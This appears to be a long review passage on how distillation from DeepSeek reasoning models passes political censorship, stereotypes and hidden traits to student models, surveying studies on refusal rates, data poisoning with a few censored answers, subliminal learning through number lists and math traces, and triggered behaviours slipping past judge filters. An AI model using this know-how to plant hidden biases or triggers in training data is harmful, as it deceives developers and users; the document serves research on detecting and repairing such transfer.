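Unlike a hand-off, in which the second model only reads a trace, distillation changes the student's weights, so the teacher's text can affect everything the student writes afterwards. Developers distil reasoning models mainly because smaller students cost less to run. *DeepSeek-R1* describes R1's six students as a way to widen access while using less energy. Those students are the best test of whether training text passes on political censorship, because two of them started from Llama, an American company's model.

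### How a student learns a bias

The developer collects questions, has the teacher write a trace and an answer for each, and filters out some of the results, such as wrong solutions. The student then learns to reproduce the rest token by token.

For a reasoning teacher, the distillation objective has one term for the trace and one for the answer. With $D$ for the set of examples that pass the filter, training minimises

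$$L(\phi) = -\sum_{(q,z,a)\in D}\big[\log p_\phi(z \mid q) + \log p_\phi(a \mid q, z)\big]$$

where each logarithm is itself a sum over tokens. The first term teaches the student to write traces like the teacher's, and the second teaches it to answer from them as the teacher did. The student can therefore learn a slanted choice of considerations, and it can also learn to leave out of the answer what the trace contained.

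The model computes its token probabilities from a score for every possible token. At a position where the teacher wrote $y_t$, training pushes the score of each candidate token $v$ in proportion to

$$\mathbf{1}[v = y_t] - p_\phi(v \mid q, y_{<t})$$

where the first term is 1 for the teacher's token and 0 for all others. The teacher's token becomes more likely and the rest less likely, and the push is strongest where the student had considered the teacher's token improbable. Nothing in this expression depends on whether the text is true or fair. A digit in a proof and an adjective in a description of Taiwan have the same kind of effect on the student.

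Suppose that a share $r$ of the examples on some subject contain a stock patriotic answer, and that the student gives this answer with probability $s$. The average loss from the choice is

$$-r\log s - (1-r)\log(1-s)$$

which is lowest when $s = r$. With enough capacity and enough examples, the student will give the stock answer about as often as the training text does.

Filtering for correct answers does little to remove the bias, since no program can check an answer about Taiwan's status the way it checks a sum. Restricting the training set to mathematics and code would help more, unless the bias can also pass through text on unrelated subjects.

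*Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this text-based method from logit-based distillation, in which the student also learns from the probabilities the teacher gave to other likely tokens. A political lean too slight to show in most of the teacher's answers could still show in those probabilities.

### Censorship in R1's own answers

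In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English questions that R1 censored but that three other models (GPT-4o, o3-mini-high and a small Llama model) did not flag as harmful. About 90% came from Reddit and Twitter. R1 left its reasoning trace empty every time, then gave a stock statement favourable to China in 97.3% of cases and refused to answer in the other 2.7%.

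The researchers selected these questions for being censored, so they couldn't use them to measure how common censorship is. They therefore wrote 30 new questions for each of 96 sensitive subjects. R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 of the subjects. Naseh and colleagues report that the censorship persists when people run R1 on their own machines, so at least some of it is in the weights. Qiu and colleagues couldn't establish this from their test of the online service.

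What a student learns depends on what the developer asks the teacher to do. R1 showed no sign of censorship when it summarised or translated articles that the Chinese authorities had suppressed. A developer who collected only R1's summaries might therefore pick up far fewer refusals and stock statements than one who collected its answers to direct questions. The language of the questions also matters. The 10,030 questions triggered censorship 99.6% of the time when translated into Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi.

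R1's students also learned from V3, which supplied much of their general training data. V3 censored 1,344 of the same questions, or 13.4%, so the text on sensitive subjects in that data may contain much less censorship than R1's own answers.

### A Llama model that refuses to discuss Taiwan

In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested a model they call DeepSeek-R1-70B. They describe it as a variant of Llama-3.3-70B fine-tuned for reasoning, which makes it R1's largest Llama-based student, not R1 itself.

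Their method searches for refused topics without a fixed list of questions. They had the model continue a sentence that began to list forbidden topics. For each new topic, the model then wrote six requests for help and tried to answer them. If it failed to write or answer at least half, the topic counted as refused and became the starting point for another list. As a check, the researchers tried the method on Tulu 3, whose developers have published the topics it learned to refuse, and found 83% of them.

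The Llama-based student refused requests about Taiwan, Hong Kong, Tibet, Xinjiang, human rights, protests, the Chinese political system and COVID-19. The search found no such refusals in the original Llama, an American model. This is the most direct evidence that a student acquired political censorship during distillation.

A topic could appear unrefused in this comparison only because the search missed it. When the researchers asked the same student directly for its forbidden topics, they detected none of its refusals on Chinese politics. The student also refused some topics unrelated to China that Llama apparently answered, such as academic dishonesty and workplace issues. Some of the change may therefore be a general increase in caution, although that wouldn't explain why so many of the new refusals concerned Chinese politics.

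Like R1, the student sometimes left its reasoning trace empty. In a balanced sample of refusals and other responses, 96% of the refusals followed an empty trace, but only 60% of the empty traces were followed by a refusal. The rest came before short, harmless answers or longer ones that matched the Chinese government's position. When Rager and colleagues forced an empty trace on 100 harmless questions, the student refused only three. An empty trace is therefore a useful warning sign of censorship, but causes little of it by itself.

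The wording of some refusals also suggests that they came from DeepSeek's training text. Naseh and colleagues give examples in which R1 and one of its students refuse with the same two sentences, the second of which is "I am an AI assistant designed to provide helpful and harmless responses." The two models are unlikely to have produced this wording independently. But the sentences could have come from V3's part of the data, so they are better evidence of transfer from DeepSeek's models in general than from R1 in particular.

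Rager and colleagues caution that their method can't determine whether a refusal comes from deliberate training or from unintended generalisation. In the example from Naseh and colleagues, the student introduced itself as DeepSeek-R1, made by a Chinese company, before it refused. A model that has learned to present itself this way might also produce refusals that its pre-training text associates with Chinese products, even on topics missing from the distillation data.

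### Why counts of censorship disagree

Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, tested three of R1's Qwen-based students on 1,455 questions likely to offend the Chinese Communist Party and, for comparison, on 513 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones. The table shows how often each student refused and how often it left its trace empty.

| Student | Refused, sensitive | Refused, harmful | Empty trace, sensitive | Empty trace, harmful |
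|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 25.0% | 6.6% | 59.8% | 2.0% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 32.4% | 23.0% | 75.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 43.6% | 25.7% | 74.8% | 2.9% |

All three students refused politically sensitive questions more often than harmful requests. They answered another 33% to 44% of the sensitive questions, depending on the student, with an empty reasoning trace, and these answers often followed the government's line. Ordinary caution probably doesn't explain the empty traces, since they were rare with harmful requests.

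The students still had the information that censorship kept out of their answers. When Cyberey and Evans changed the internal activity of the student with 7 billion weights to make it reason, it listed reasons why the Tiananmen Square crackdown is a taboo subject in China.

Naseh and colleagues found almost no censorship when they gave their 10,030 questions to all six students, which censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of them. The 70-billion-weight Llama student had the lowest rate, although Rager and colleagues had found many refusals in the same model. Fortune (2025) ran an eight-billion-weight student on a laptop and also found censorship "far less consistent" than on DeepSeek's official service.

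The prompt format could explain much of the disagreement. Cyberey and Evans ended each prompt with the tag that opens the trace, so the student generated the line break that followed. The student skipped its reasoning if it generated a double line break and reasoned as usual if it generated a single one. DeepSeek recommends putting the single line break in the prompt so that the model always reasons. If Naseh and colleagues did this, their students could rarely have left the trace empty. Their results fit this explanation, because almost all of the students' few censored responses contained some reasoning, while all of R1's censored responses had empty traces.

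Neither study compares the two formats on the same questions, and the two studies used different questions, so the explanation remains a conjecture. If it is correct, users of these student models could see more or less censorship depending on whether the company hosting the model adds a line break.

The Qwen-based students are also weaker evidence of transfer than the Llama-based ones. Qwen comes from Alibaba, another Chinese company, and had its own restrictions. One of Cyberey and Evans's two question sets consisted of questions that an earlier Qwen model had refused. The students might have kept some of Qwen's refusals and learned others from DeepSeek's text.

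Two findings suggest that the students' censorship doesn't come only from Qwen. The ordinary Qwen2.5 models don't write traces between DeepSeek's tags, so they can't have taught the students to leave the space between those tags empty. QwQ-32B, which Alibaba trained to reason, refused only 13 of Naseh and colleagues' 10,030 questions. Testing the original Qwen2.5 models on Cyberey and Evans's questions would show more directly how much of the students' censorship was new.

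### How much biased text a student needs

Naseh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus a few censored answers about Taiwan. When the training data included 30 censored answers, under 3% of the total, the model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan (95.5%). With ten, it censored 82% of its answers.

The censorship barely showed on standard benchmarks. The student trained with 30 censored answers scored 81.2% on MATH-500, compared with 84.6% for a student trained without any, and scored slightly higher than that student on two other tests. A developer who checked only such scores would probably accept the censored model.

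Adding more censored answers also increased censorship on sensitive subjects other than Taiwan, and led the student to skip its reasoning more often on questions about biology, chemistry and physics. A student may thus apply a restriction more widely than the examples did.

Uniform wording made the censorship easier to learn. When the ten added answers all used the same refusal sentence, the rate rose from 82% to 98.5%. This might help explain how a student could learn a fixed phrase from DeepSeek's training text even if few examples contained it.

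The experiment shows how easily a student can learn censorship, but it doesn't explain the rates in R1's students. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how many of the 800,000 examples dealt with sensitive subjects. About 23,000 would match the share in the experiment, but it isn't clear whether the share or the number matters more. The experiment also used a Qwen base model, which might learn this type of censorship more readily than Llama would.

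Chaudhari and colleagues found that a bias deliberately planted in a teacher can also pass to its students, sometimes in a stronger form.

### Stereotypes in distilled models

Stereotypes are harder to trace than censorship because every large model already has some before it learns from a teacher. Kini and colleagues included distilled models when they compared training methods, using about 3,460 prompts with five responses to each. The table shows the percentage of responses that a judge model labeled as stereotyped.

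| Training method | Neutral instructions | Instructions pushing for bias, no group named |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction-tuned models | 4.91% | 1.82% |
| Fine-tuning on traces | 4.46% | 6.85% |
| Distillation | 10.50% | 8.75% |
| Reinforcement learning | 14.40% | 11.15% |

With neutral instructions, the distilled models gave stereotyped responses about twice as often as the ordinary ones. The rate of toxic language rose much less, from 17.72% to 20.28%. A developer who screened a distilled model only for toxic language would therefore miss most of the increase in stereotyping.

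Kini and colleagues suggest that distillation can propagate or amplify a teacher's biases, but their results don't show that the students' stereotypes came from the teacher. They tested only models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, which excludes the teacher, R1, so the students' rates of stereotyping can't be compared with the teacher's.

Some students were also compared with ordinary models that weren't their starting points. DeepSeek built its 1.5-billion-weight student from a Qwen base model specialised in mathematics, whereas Kini and colleagues compared it with an instruction-tuned Qwen model. Instruction tuning often discourages stereotyped answers, so the student may have given more of them because it missed that training.

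The labels in the table overlap as well. The fine-tuning group includes s1.1, which was trained on R1's traces, and the reinforcement-learning group includes DeepScaleR, which started from R1's 1.5-billion-weight student. All three groups therefore contain models that learned from R1's text. The training set for s1.1 had only 1,000 examples, mostly math and science problems, while R1's own students also learned from general conversation. This might explain why stereotyping under neutral instructions rose in the distillation group but not in the fine-tuning group, although the amount of training also differed.

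Kini and colleagues also propose that models become less trustworthy the further training moves them from their original behaviour. They measured this distance as the Kullback–Leibler divergence on neutral ethics questions, which was 26.59 for a distilled model and 409.57 for a model fine-tuned on traces. Yet the fine-tuning group had the lower stereotype rate under both sets of instructions in the table. They didn't measure the distance on the stereotype prompts, but these figures give little reason to think that distance alone explains the increase.

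By contrast, Wu, Tao and colleagues found that a Llama-based student gave stereotyped answers to BBQ's ambiguous questions about half as often as an ordinary Llama model. Those questions allow "unknown" as an answer, while Kini and colleagues' prompts asked the model to agree or disagree with a statement. Whether distillation appears to increase stereotyping therefore depends on the task, and the evidence that the teacher is responsible is weak.

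### Why a student can be more biased than its teacher

*Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri, 2025) found that students often relied more on misleading shortcuts than their teachers did, even though the training objective rewards a student for matching the training text. One such shortcut is to identify a bird in a photograph as a waterbird because there is water behind it. The researchers trained teachers with eight methods meant to discourage shortcuts, distilled them into models of various sizes, and tested both teachers and students on ordinary examples and on difficult ones where the shortcut fails.

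On average, students scored 5.1 points below their teachers on the ordinary examples and 7.3 points below on the difficult ones. The students picked up less of the debiasing than of the teachers' general skill. They also relied more on shortcuts than models of the same size trained without a teacher. Training with a teacher raised scores on ordinary examples but hardly changed them on difficult ones.

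A larger teacher didn't reliably help. For the smallest students under standard training, a larger teacher increased the gap between ordinary and difficult examples from 6.5 to 8.1 points. Students did best when close to their teachers in size. This could matter for reasoning models, since R1's largest student has about a tenth as many weights as R1. But the experiments used logit-based distillation with much smaller language and image classifiers, and they studied shortcuts in datasets, not stereotypes in written answers.

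One probable reason for the loss is that a small model has room for fewer patterns, and learning a common shortcut reduces the training loss more than learning a rare exception to it. Another is that a training set captures only part of the teacher's behaviour and may contain few examples related to ethics or truthfulness, as Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*. A teacher might reliably avoid a stereotype in conversations about hiring, but a student that was not trained on such conversations has no text from which to learn this.

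The filter can make the text more biased than the teacher. Let $\rho$ be the share of the teacher's original answers that are biased, and let $k_b$ and $k_u$ be the shares of biased and unbiased answers that pass the filter. The share of biased answers in the training set is then

$$r = \frac{\rho k_b}{\rho k_b + (1-\rho)k_u}$$

Suppose that half of a teacher's answers on some subject are stock statements, and that a filter for fluent, confident writing keeps 90% of these but only 60% of the more hesitant, balanced answers. The stock statements then make up 60% of the training set. (These figures are invented.)

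The temperature used to generate text can add to the bias. A temperature below 1 makes a model choose its most likely tokens more often, because it raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, a teacher's next token might begin a biased answer with probability 60% and an unbiased one with probability 40%. At a temperature of 0.6, which DeepSeek recommends for R1's students, the biased answer appears 66% of the time. If a student learns that share exactly and also runs at 0.6, it will give the biased answer 76% of the time, so its users will see more bias than the teacher's users do.

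Students don't always get worse. Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri also found difficult examples that students answered correctly and their teachers got wrong. A student can also be fairer if a developer chooses the training text for that purpose, as Kabra, Jha and Reddy did.

### Repairing a student

Better training data was the most effective remedy in Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri's experiments. They used either examples selected to make the shortcuts less useful or image sets with equal numbers from every subgroup. They also tried distilling in stages through models of intermediate size, and starting the student from some of the teacher's weights. The table shows how far students remained behind their teachers on average.

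| Method | Ordinary examples | Difficult examples |
|---|---|---|
| Standard distillation | 5.1 points | 7.3 points |
| Better training data | 2.3 points | 5.4 points |
| Distillation in stages | 3.6 points | 5.9 points |
| Starting from the teacher's weights | 4.7 points | 6.5 points |

All three remedies require control of the distillation. A company that downloads a finished student usually has neither the original training text nor the means to repeat the process. It can train the student further, as Perplexity did with R1 to make R1 1776, but further training can damage other abilities.

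Shubham and colleagues designed a repair for this situation. It uses pairs of responses, one desirable and one undesirable, such as a statement about repaying a loan and one about never repaying it. Other text stands in for the missing training set. With $\phi_0$ for the student's original weights, the repair looks for new weights $\phi$ that minimise

$$\Psi(\phi, \phi_0) + \beta\,L_{\text{pref}}(\phi) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \phi - \phi_0 \rVert^2$$

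$\Psi$ measures how much the student's predictions change on the stand-in text. $L_{\text{pref}}$ falls as the model favours the desirable responses more, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the repair promotes the new behaviour. The last term penalises large changes to the weights, with a strength set by $\lambda$.

In tests on six small student models, scores for machine ethics improved by 5.3% to 8.6% and scores for truthfulness by 1.6% to 6.1%. The students' ability to predict ordinary text fell by at most 1.6%. The scores measure how strongly a model prefers one of two responses over the other, so an 8% improvement doesn't mean 8% fewer bad answers. The largest gain in machine ethics moved a student's score from −3.51 to −3.81, where lower is better.

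Shubham and colleagues didn't report scores for the teachers, so their results don't show how much of the problem distillation had caused. Their largest student had 1.2 billion weights, and they tested neither stereotypes nor political answers. To use the method against censorship, a developer could pair a factual account of the Tiananmen Square crackdown with the stock refusal. A political lean would be harder to repair, because someone has to decide which of two accounts of a tax plan is balanced, and the student would learn that person's judgement.

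## Whether bias passes through training text on unrelated subjects

A developer who wants a reasoning model's skill but not its censorship could train the student only on the teacher's mathematics, code or financial analysis, so that it never sees a stock answer about Taiwan. But in some experiments, students have acquired a teacher's traits from text that never mentions those traits, an effect called subliminal learning. The effect is strongest when the teacher and student started from the same weights, and most developers who distil another company's model start from different ones.

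### The number-sequence experiment

Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning in 2025. In their best-known experiment, a system prompt tells a teacher model that it loves owls, and the teacher then continues lists of numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example, in which the list begins 192, 437, 362 and the teacher adds up to ten more values. A program discards any reply that contains anything but numbers in the requested format. The student, a fresh copy of the same model, trains on the remaining lists without seeing the system prompt, and afterwards it often names the owl as its favourite animal.

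Any training on numbers might change a model's favourite animal, so the experiment needs a control student trained on lists written without the owl prompt. In another control, Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers across all of a teacher's replies to test whether particular numbers carry the trait regardless of their order. Shuffling sharply reduced the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, according to *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026).

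Cloud and colleagues also tested reasoning traces, which are closer to what developers distil. Earlier training had made their teacher model misaligned, meaning it sometimes gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. The teacher solved school mathematics problems, and the researchers removed traces that reached a wrong result or showed signs of misalignment. Students trained on the remaining traces still gave some harmful answers to questions unrelated to mathematics.

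Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, later also found the effect with mathematics and code. They trained students on worked solutions to school mathematics problems written by teachers with a favourite animal, and on Python code written by teachers with a favourite colour. In both cases, the students' preferences shifted in ways that depended on the teacher's preference. Filtering for correct, on-topic text therefore doesn't rule out transfer.

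The effect mostly disappeared when Cloud and colleagues used a teacher and student with different base models. They offered a mathematical explanation.

### Why shared starting weights matter

Suppose the teacher and student both start from weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher acquires its trait through a small change $\Delta$ to those weights. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix of rates at which the model's output scores on input $x$ change with each weight. The teacher's scores on $x$ then differ from the student's initial scores by about $J(x)\Delta$.

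The student now learns to imitate the teacher on some set of inputs, such as lists of numbers. If training minimises the squared difference between their scores, the student's first step is in the direction

$$d \approx \mathbb{E}_x\big[J(x)^\top J(x)\big]\,\Delta$$

To see whether this step moves the student towards the teacher, multiply $d$ by $\Delta$:

$$d \cdot \Delta \approx \mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert J(x)\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

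The right-hand side is an average of squares, so it can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher unless the teacher's change has no effect on these inputs, in which case the step is neutral. The argument doesn't require $x$ to be related to the trait. Training on token probabilities weights the average, but it still can't be negative.

If the teacher's change was a small training step that increased its preference for owls, a small step in direction $d$ also increases the student's preference or leaves it unchanged.

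The argument rests on several assumptions:

- The teacher and student have the same starting weights.
- The teacher's change is small enough for the approximation to hold.
- The student takes one small step. Real training takes thousands, and later steps might undo the first.
- The student learns from the teacher's full probabilities, or from enough sampled text to approximate them. Filtering the text changes what the student imitates.

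The theorem gives the direction of the effect, but *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) notes that it settles only whether transfer can happen, not how much. It also applies to the teacher's change as a whole, not to each trait separately. A model such as R1 learned mathematics, formatting and censorship in the same post-training, so a student could move towards R1 overall without becoming more censored.

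The second step of the argument fails if the teacher and student have different starting weights. The difference between their scores then reflects $\Delta$ plus everything else on which the models disagree. The same weight also does different things in the two networks. Imitating the teacher's numbers could therefore move the student towards preferring owls, move it away from them, or leave that preference unchanged.

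The six models distilled from R1 started from Qwen and Llama, so the theorem gives no reason to expect them to pick up censorship from training on R1's mathematical text. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 come closer to meeting the theorem's condition because they share a base model.

A small network that recognises handwritten digits shows the effect without any language. Feng and colleagues used a version with ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. A teacher network learns to classify digits through the first ten. A student network with the same starting weights then learns only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student learns to classify digits even though its training includes no images of them.

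Madl used this kind of network to test whether the first step predicts the outcome. He measured the angle between $d$ and $\Delta$ before training the student. The closer the two directions were, the better the student later classified digits, with a rank correlation of about 0.95. The same measure wasn't a reliable warning in language models, so a developer can't yet use it to approve a training set in advance.

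### Whether the effect depends on low-cost training

The theorem allows for an effect too small to notice, and researchers disagree about when it is large. Much of the disagreement concerns LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap form of fine-tuning. Instead of changing a weight matrix $W_0$ directly, LoRA keeps it fixed and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

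The rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the change can have, and $\alpha$ scales the size of that change. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix contains about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead, about 0.4% as many.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained student models on 10,000 number lists at various LoRA ranks. The transfer of preferences to the students was weak at low ranks, rose to a peak and then declined as rank increased. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and preferences for eagles, owls and wolves at rank 64. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights (full fine-tuning). They concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile product of LoRA's settings.

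Feng and colleagues showed that this conclusion was wrong. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for every rank, but the lowest ranks need a much higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank increased. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time. A fully fine-tuned student did so only 3% of the time, but full fine-tuning also produced strong transfer with 500,000 lists. Tang and colleagues also found transfer under full fine-tuning in a much smaller model.

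Limiting the student's freedom in other ways had a similar effect. At rank 128 and with 10,000 lists, the student never named the cat, but adding a penalty on large weights raised the rate to 78%. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student can fit the lists either by memorising them or by developing a liking for cats, a single simple change that makes every list slightly more probable. Memorising takes more capacity, so a restricted student is more likely to make the simple change.

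Developers often use LoRA and weight penalties to limit unintended changes to a model, but here they made one more likely. However, Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate at which each student showed the trait most strongly. When they instead chose the rate at which each student best predicted new lists from the teacher, which is closer to normal practice, preferences for cats and dolphins still transferred, but those for owls and dogs hardly did at any LoRA rank.

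Nief and colleagues' other main finding is that the effect can depend on the system prompt. They trained one student on lists from a teacher biased towards wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. At rank 8, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals when tested with the same prompt, but in 0.9% when the test prompt called it Qwen. A company that distils a model under one system prompt and sells it under another could therefore remove much of the effect without knowing it, or miss it by testing with the wrong prompt.

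*Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that even when the teacher and student were the same model, teachers prompted to have a preference passed it on to a meaningful degree in only one of four models.

### Students built on a different model

The theorem doesn't cover the case that matters to most developers who distil DeepSeek into an American model. Tang and colleagues studied that case with Pythia, a family of small open models whose developers trained several versions from different random starting weights and with the training data in different orders. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, trained students on numbers the teachers generated, and compared the students with controls. The table shows how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control, and by how much it typically rose in those cases.

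| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, a different family | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer was statistically detectable in every row, so it doesn't require shared starting weights, though they make a large difference to its size. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models tended to follow long training that damaged the students' general language ability, and a developer would probably notice that damage.

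Larger models show a similar gap. Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Llama model on the same million lists of numbers, generated by a Qwen model biased toward cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 before training.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill instead of a preference. The teacher, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, had learned to count letters in text, and the students trained on its answers to 11,000 ordinary instructions. A student with the same base model reached 59.8% accuracy at counting letters in one version of the experiment, compared with 26.6% for a control trained on the base model's answers. A student built on Nvidia's Nemotron scored 9.5%, and its control scored 9.3%. Nemotron could learn the skill through direct training, which raised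 its accuracy to 80.9%, but did not learn it from the unrelated answers.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives a possible reason for the difference. Inside a model, a prompt such as "You love owls" acts much like adding a fixed pattern of activity, called a steering vector. A student can imitate the teacher's text more closely by learning to produce this pattern itself, which also gives it the trait. But part of the pattern is specific to the model, so the corresponding patterns in Qwen and Llama make different numbers more probable.

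Whether a bias passes also depends on the form of distillation. In on-policy distillation, which DeepSeek used to combine V4's specialists, the student writes the text and learns from the teacher's token probabilities. Tang and colleagues used this method to pass on a preference for bears and succeeded in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. The students' text never mentioned bears, but the teacher's probabilities included one for the word "bear" at every position. When the researchers removed animal names from the training objective, almost none of the preference passed from a Pythia model with 160 million weights to one with 410 million.

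A model trained on a teacher model's probabilities may learn about subjects that the training text never mentions. Developers who use a commercial API usually have to train on the finished text alone, which doesn't contain this information.

### What the student acquires

A student may acquire a trait close to the teacher's instead of the same one. Zhao and Zhong gave each teacher a favourite from 30 animals, cities or colours, then measured how much the probability of each option rose in the student's answers. In one case, the teacher's favourite was emerald, but the probability of green rose more than that of emerald. In 678 of 900 tests, some other option gained more than the teacher's favourite.

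Students put the teacher's favourite first in 25% of the tests, compared with the 3%, or one in 30, expected if they had changed at random. In 508 of the tests, at least one option from the same group as the favourite, such as another shade of green, gained more than the favourite did. All of these students shared a base model with their teachers. If political traits behave similarly, a student of a teacher that avoids criticising the Chinese government might become more favourable to China in general without refusing the same questions, and a test that only counted refusals would miss this.

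The signal may occupy only a small part of the text. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* traces it to rare tokens where teachers with different biases would have written different things. Nief and colleagues report that the effect disappeared when experimenters excluded these tokens from training. Tang and colleagues, by contrast, found a signal in how often each number appeared. They replaced every number in the teacher's lists with a random one, keeping each number's frequency about the same. Training on the new lists preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo.

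Madl asked which part of the student carries the trait, since this determines how a developer could find it. A language model has a body, which does most of the computation, and an output matrix, which turns the result into a score for every token. In one experiment, Madl removed the name of a commercial entity that the teacher favoured from the training objective. The student's probability of producing the name still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its original level. The teacher had also raised the probabilities of tokens with similar entries in the output matrix, and as the student learned these, its probability of producing the missing name rose too. The effect stopped when Madl edited the name's entry so that it no longer overlapped with the entries of those tokens.

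The result for sycophancy was different. Madl removed words that signal agreement or correction from the training objective, and the student still acquired about 63% of the teacher's sycophancy. The trait depended mainly on the body, and none of four methods for detecting it worked. Censorship is probably more like sycophancy than like a preference for a brand, because it is a way of responding under certain conditions rather than a liking for one word. If so, scanning the finished student for unusually probable words would be unlikely to reveal censorship.

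### Political figures, refusals and hidden triggers

A preference for an animal is easy to test because a one-word answer reveals it. Some experiments have used political subjects instead, mostly with training text other than lists of numbers. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that teachers passed a liking for Ronald Reagan, Stalin, the United Kingdom or Catholicism to students from another model family through normal-looking answers to open-ended prompts. The effect was imprecise, and a student of a teacher that admired Stalin sometimes came to admire Lenin instead.

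Feng and colleagues studied a version of this experiment called phantom transfer. The teacher answers everyday instructions. A filter removes every answer that mentions the target, and a judge model that knows the target removes answers with subtler signs of it. When the target was Catholicism, a small Gemma student trained on the remaining answers with a rank-2 adapter named Catholicism in 53% of its answers to questions about its preferences. A fully fine-tuned student did so in 14%.

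The filtered text still contained hints. Feng and colleagues listed words such as "grace", "reverence" and "discernment" and found at least one in about one answer in 200. A newer judge model rejected about half of a sample of those answers and only 2% of the others. When the researchers used the newer judge to filter a fresh set of text, students with rank-1 adapters named Catholicism about half as often.

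This probably explains why phantom transfer works between model families while transfer through number lists mostly doesn't. A word such as "reverence" has similar associations in every language model, so a student can respond to it without sharing the teacher's weights. Such hints also make phantom transfer a weak form of training on biased text, and not clearly a case of learning from unrelated text. For a developer, the distinction depends on the subject of the training data, because answers about budgeting or family life leave much more room for hints than solutions to equations do.

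Liking Reagan is also different from having a political lean. These experiments test which president or religion the student names as its favourite, but not whether it describes two parties' tax plans fairly.

Other experiments test refusal, which is closer to censorship. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activity of a Llama and a Qwen teacher to change how they handled harmful requests. Students trained only on the teachers' harmless text, which contained no refusals, also changed how they responded to harmful requests.

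Censorship also has a trigger, since the model behaves normally until a question touches a sensitive subject. Feng and colleagues repeated an experiment from *Beyond Owls* with a teacher that answered in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. Students with the same base model learned from the teacher's probabilities on about 90,000 number lists. Students trained with LoRA at ranks 3 to 8 acquired the behaviour most strongly and still answered in English when the name was a man's, while those trained with full fine-tuning didn't acquire it at all. A triggered behaviour can therefore pass through unrelated text, but here it took a shared base model, access to the teacher's probabilities and 16 passes through the data.

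### CTGT's test with a censored teacher

In all of these experiments, the researchers gave the teacher its trait. CTGT, a San Francisco company that builds customised models for finance and other regulated industries, tested a teacher that already had one. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (July 29, 2026), Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla trained OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on financial reasoning from DeepSeek V4 Flash, then asked the student about subjects that are sensitive in China.

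They also tested the untouched GPT-OSS-120B and a self-distilled version, which had learned from its own corrected reasoning on the same kind of problem. If the student trained on DeepSeek's text had become more censored than the untouched model, the self-distilled version would have helped show whether that text or the financial training was responsible. CTGT ran V4 Flash from downloaded weights because the companies that host it may add their own filters.

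The test consists of 152 pairs of prompts, each matching a question about China with a similar question about another country. Half of the pairs are about politics, such as the Tiananmen Square and Gwangju crackdowns. The other half are about politically significant economic events, such as the freezing of deposits at village banks in Henan and the losses that Cyprus imposed on bank depositors.

One pair of questions is about the causes of two famines. On the famine during China's Great Leap Forward, V4 Flash cited bad weather and poor agricultural management, gave no death toll and praised the government's later commitment to food security. On the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine, it named Stalin and forced collectivisation and gave a death toll of three to five million. The taught student's answer about the Great Leap Forward described collectivisation, the People's Communes and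 inflated procurement quotas.

Four judge models, from xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, scored every answer from 0 to 100. In the scores CTGT reports for the famine pair, a higher number means a franker answer. V4 Flash scored 35, 30, 40 and 8 for its answer about China and 72, 90, 90 and 74 for its answer about Ukraine. The student scored between 87 and 100 for its answer about China.

In the overall results, a higher score means more censorship. The matched gap is the score on the Chinese question in each pair minus the score on the other question, averaged over the pairs. The table shows the results for the 76 political pairs.

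| Model | Chinese subjects | Other countries | Matched gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (teacher) | 71.21 | 25.76 | 45.45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, untouched | 15.75 | 15.32 | 0.43 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, self-distilled | 15.45 | 15.24 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, taught by V4 Flash | 14.08 | 15.49 | −1.39 |

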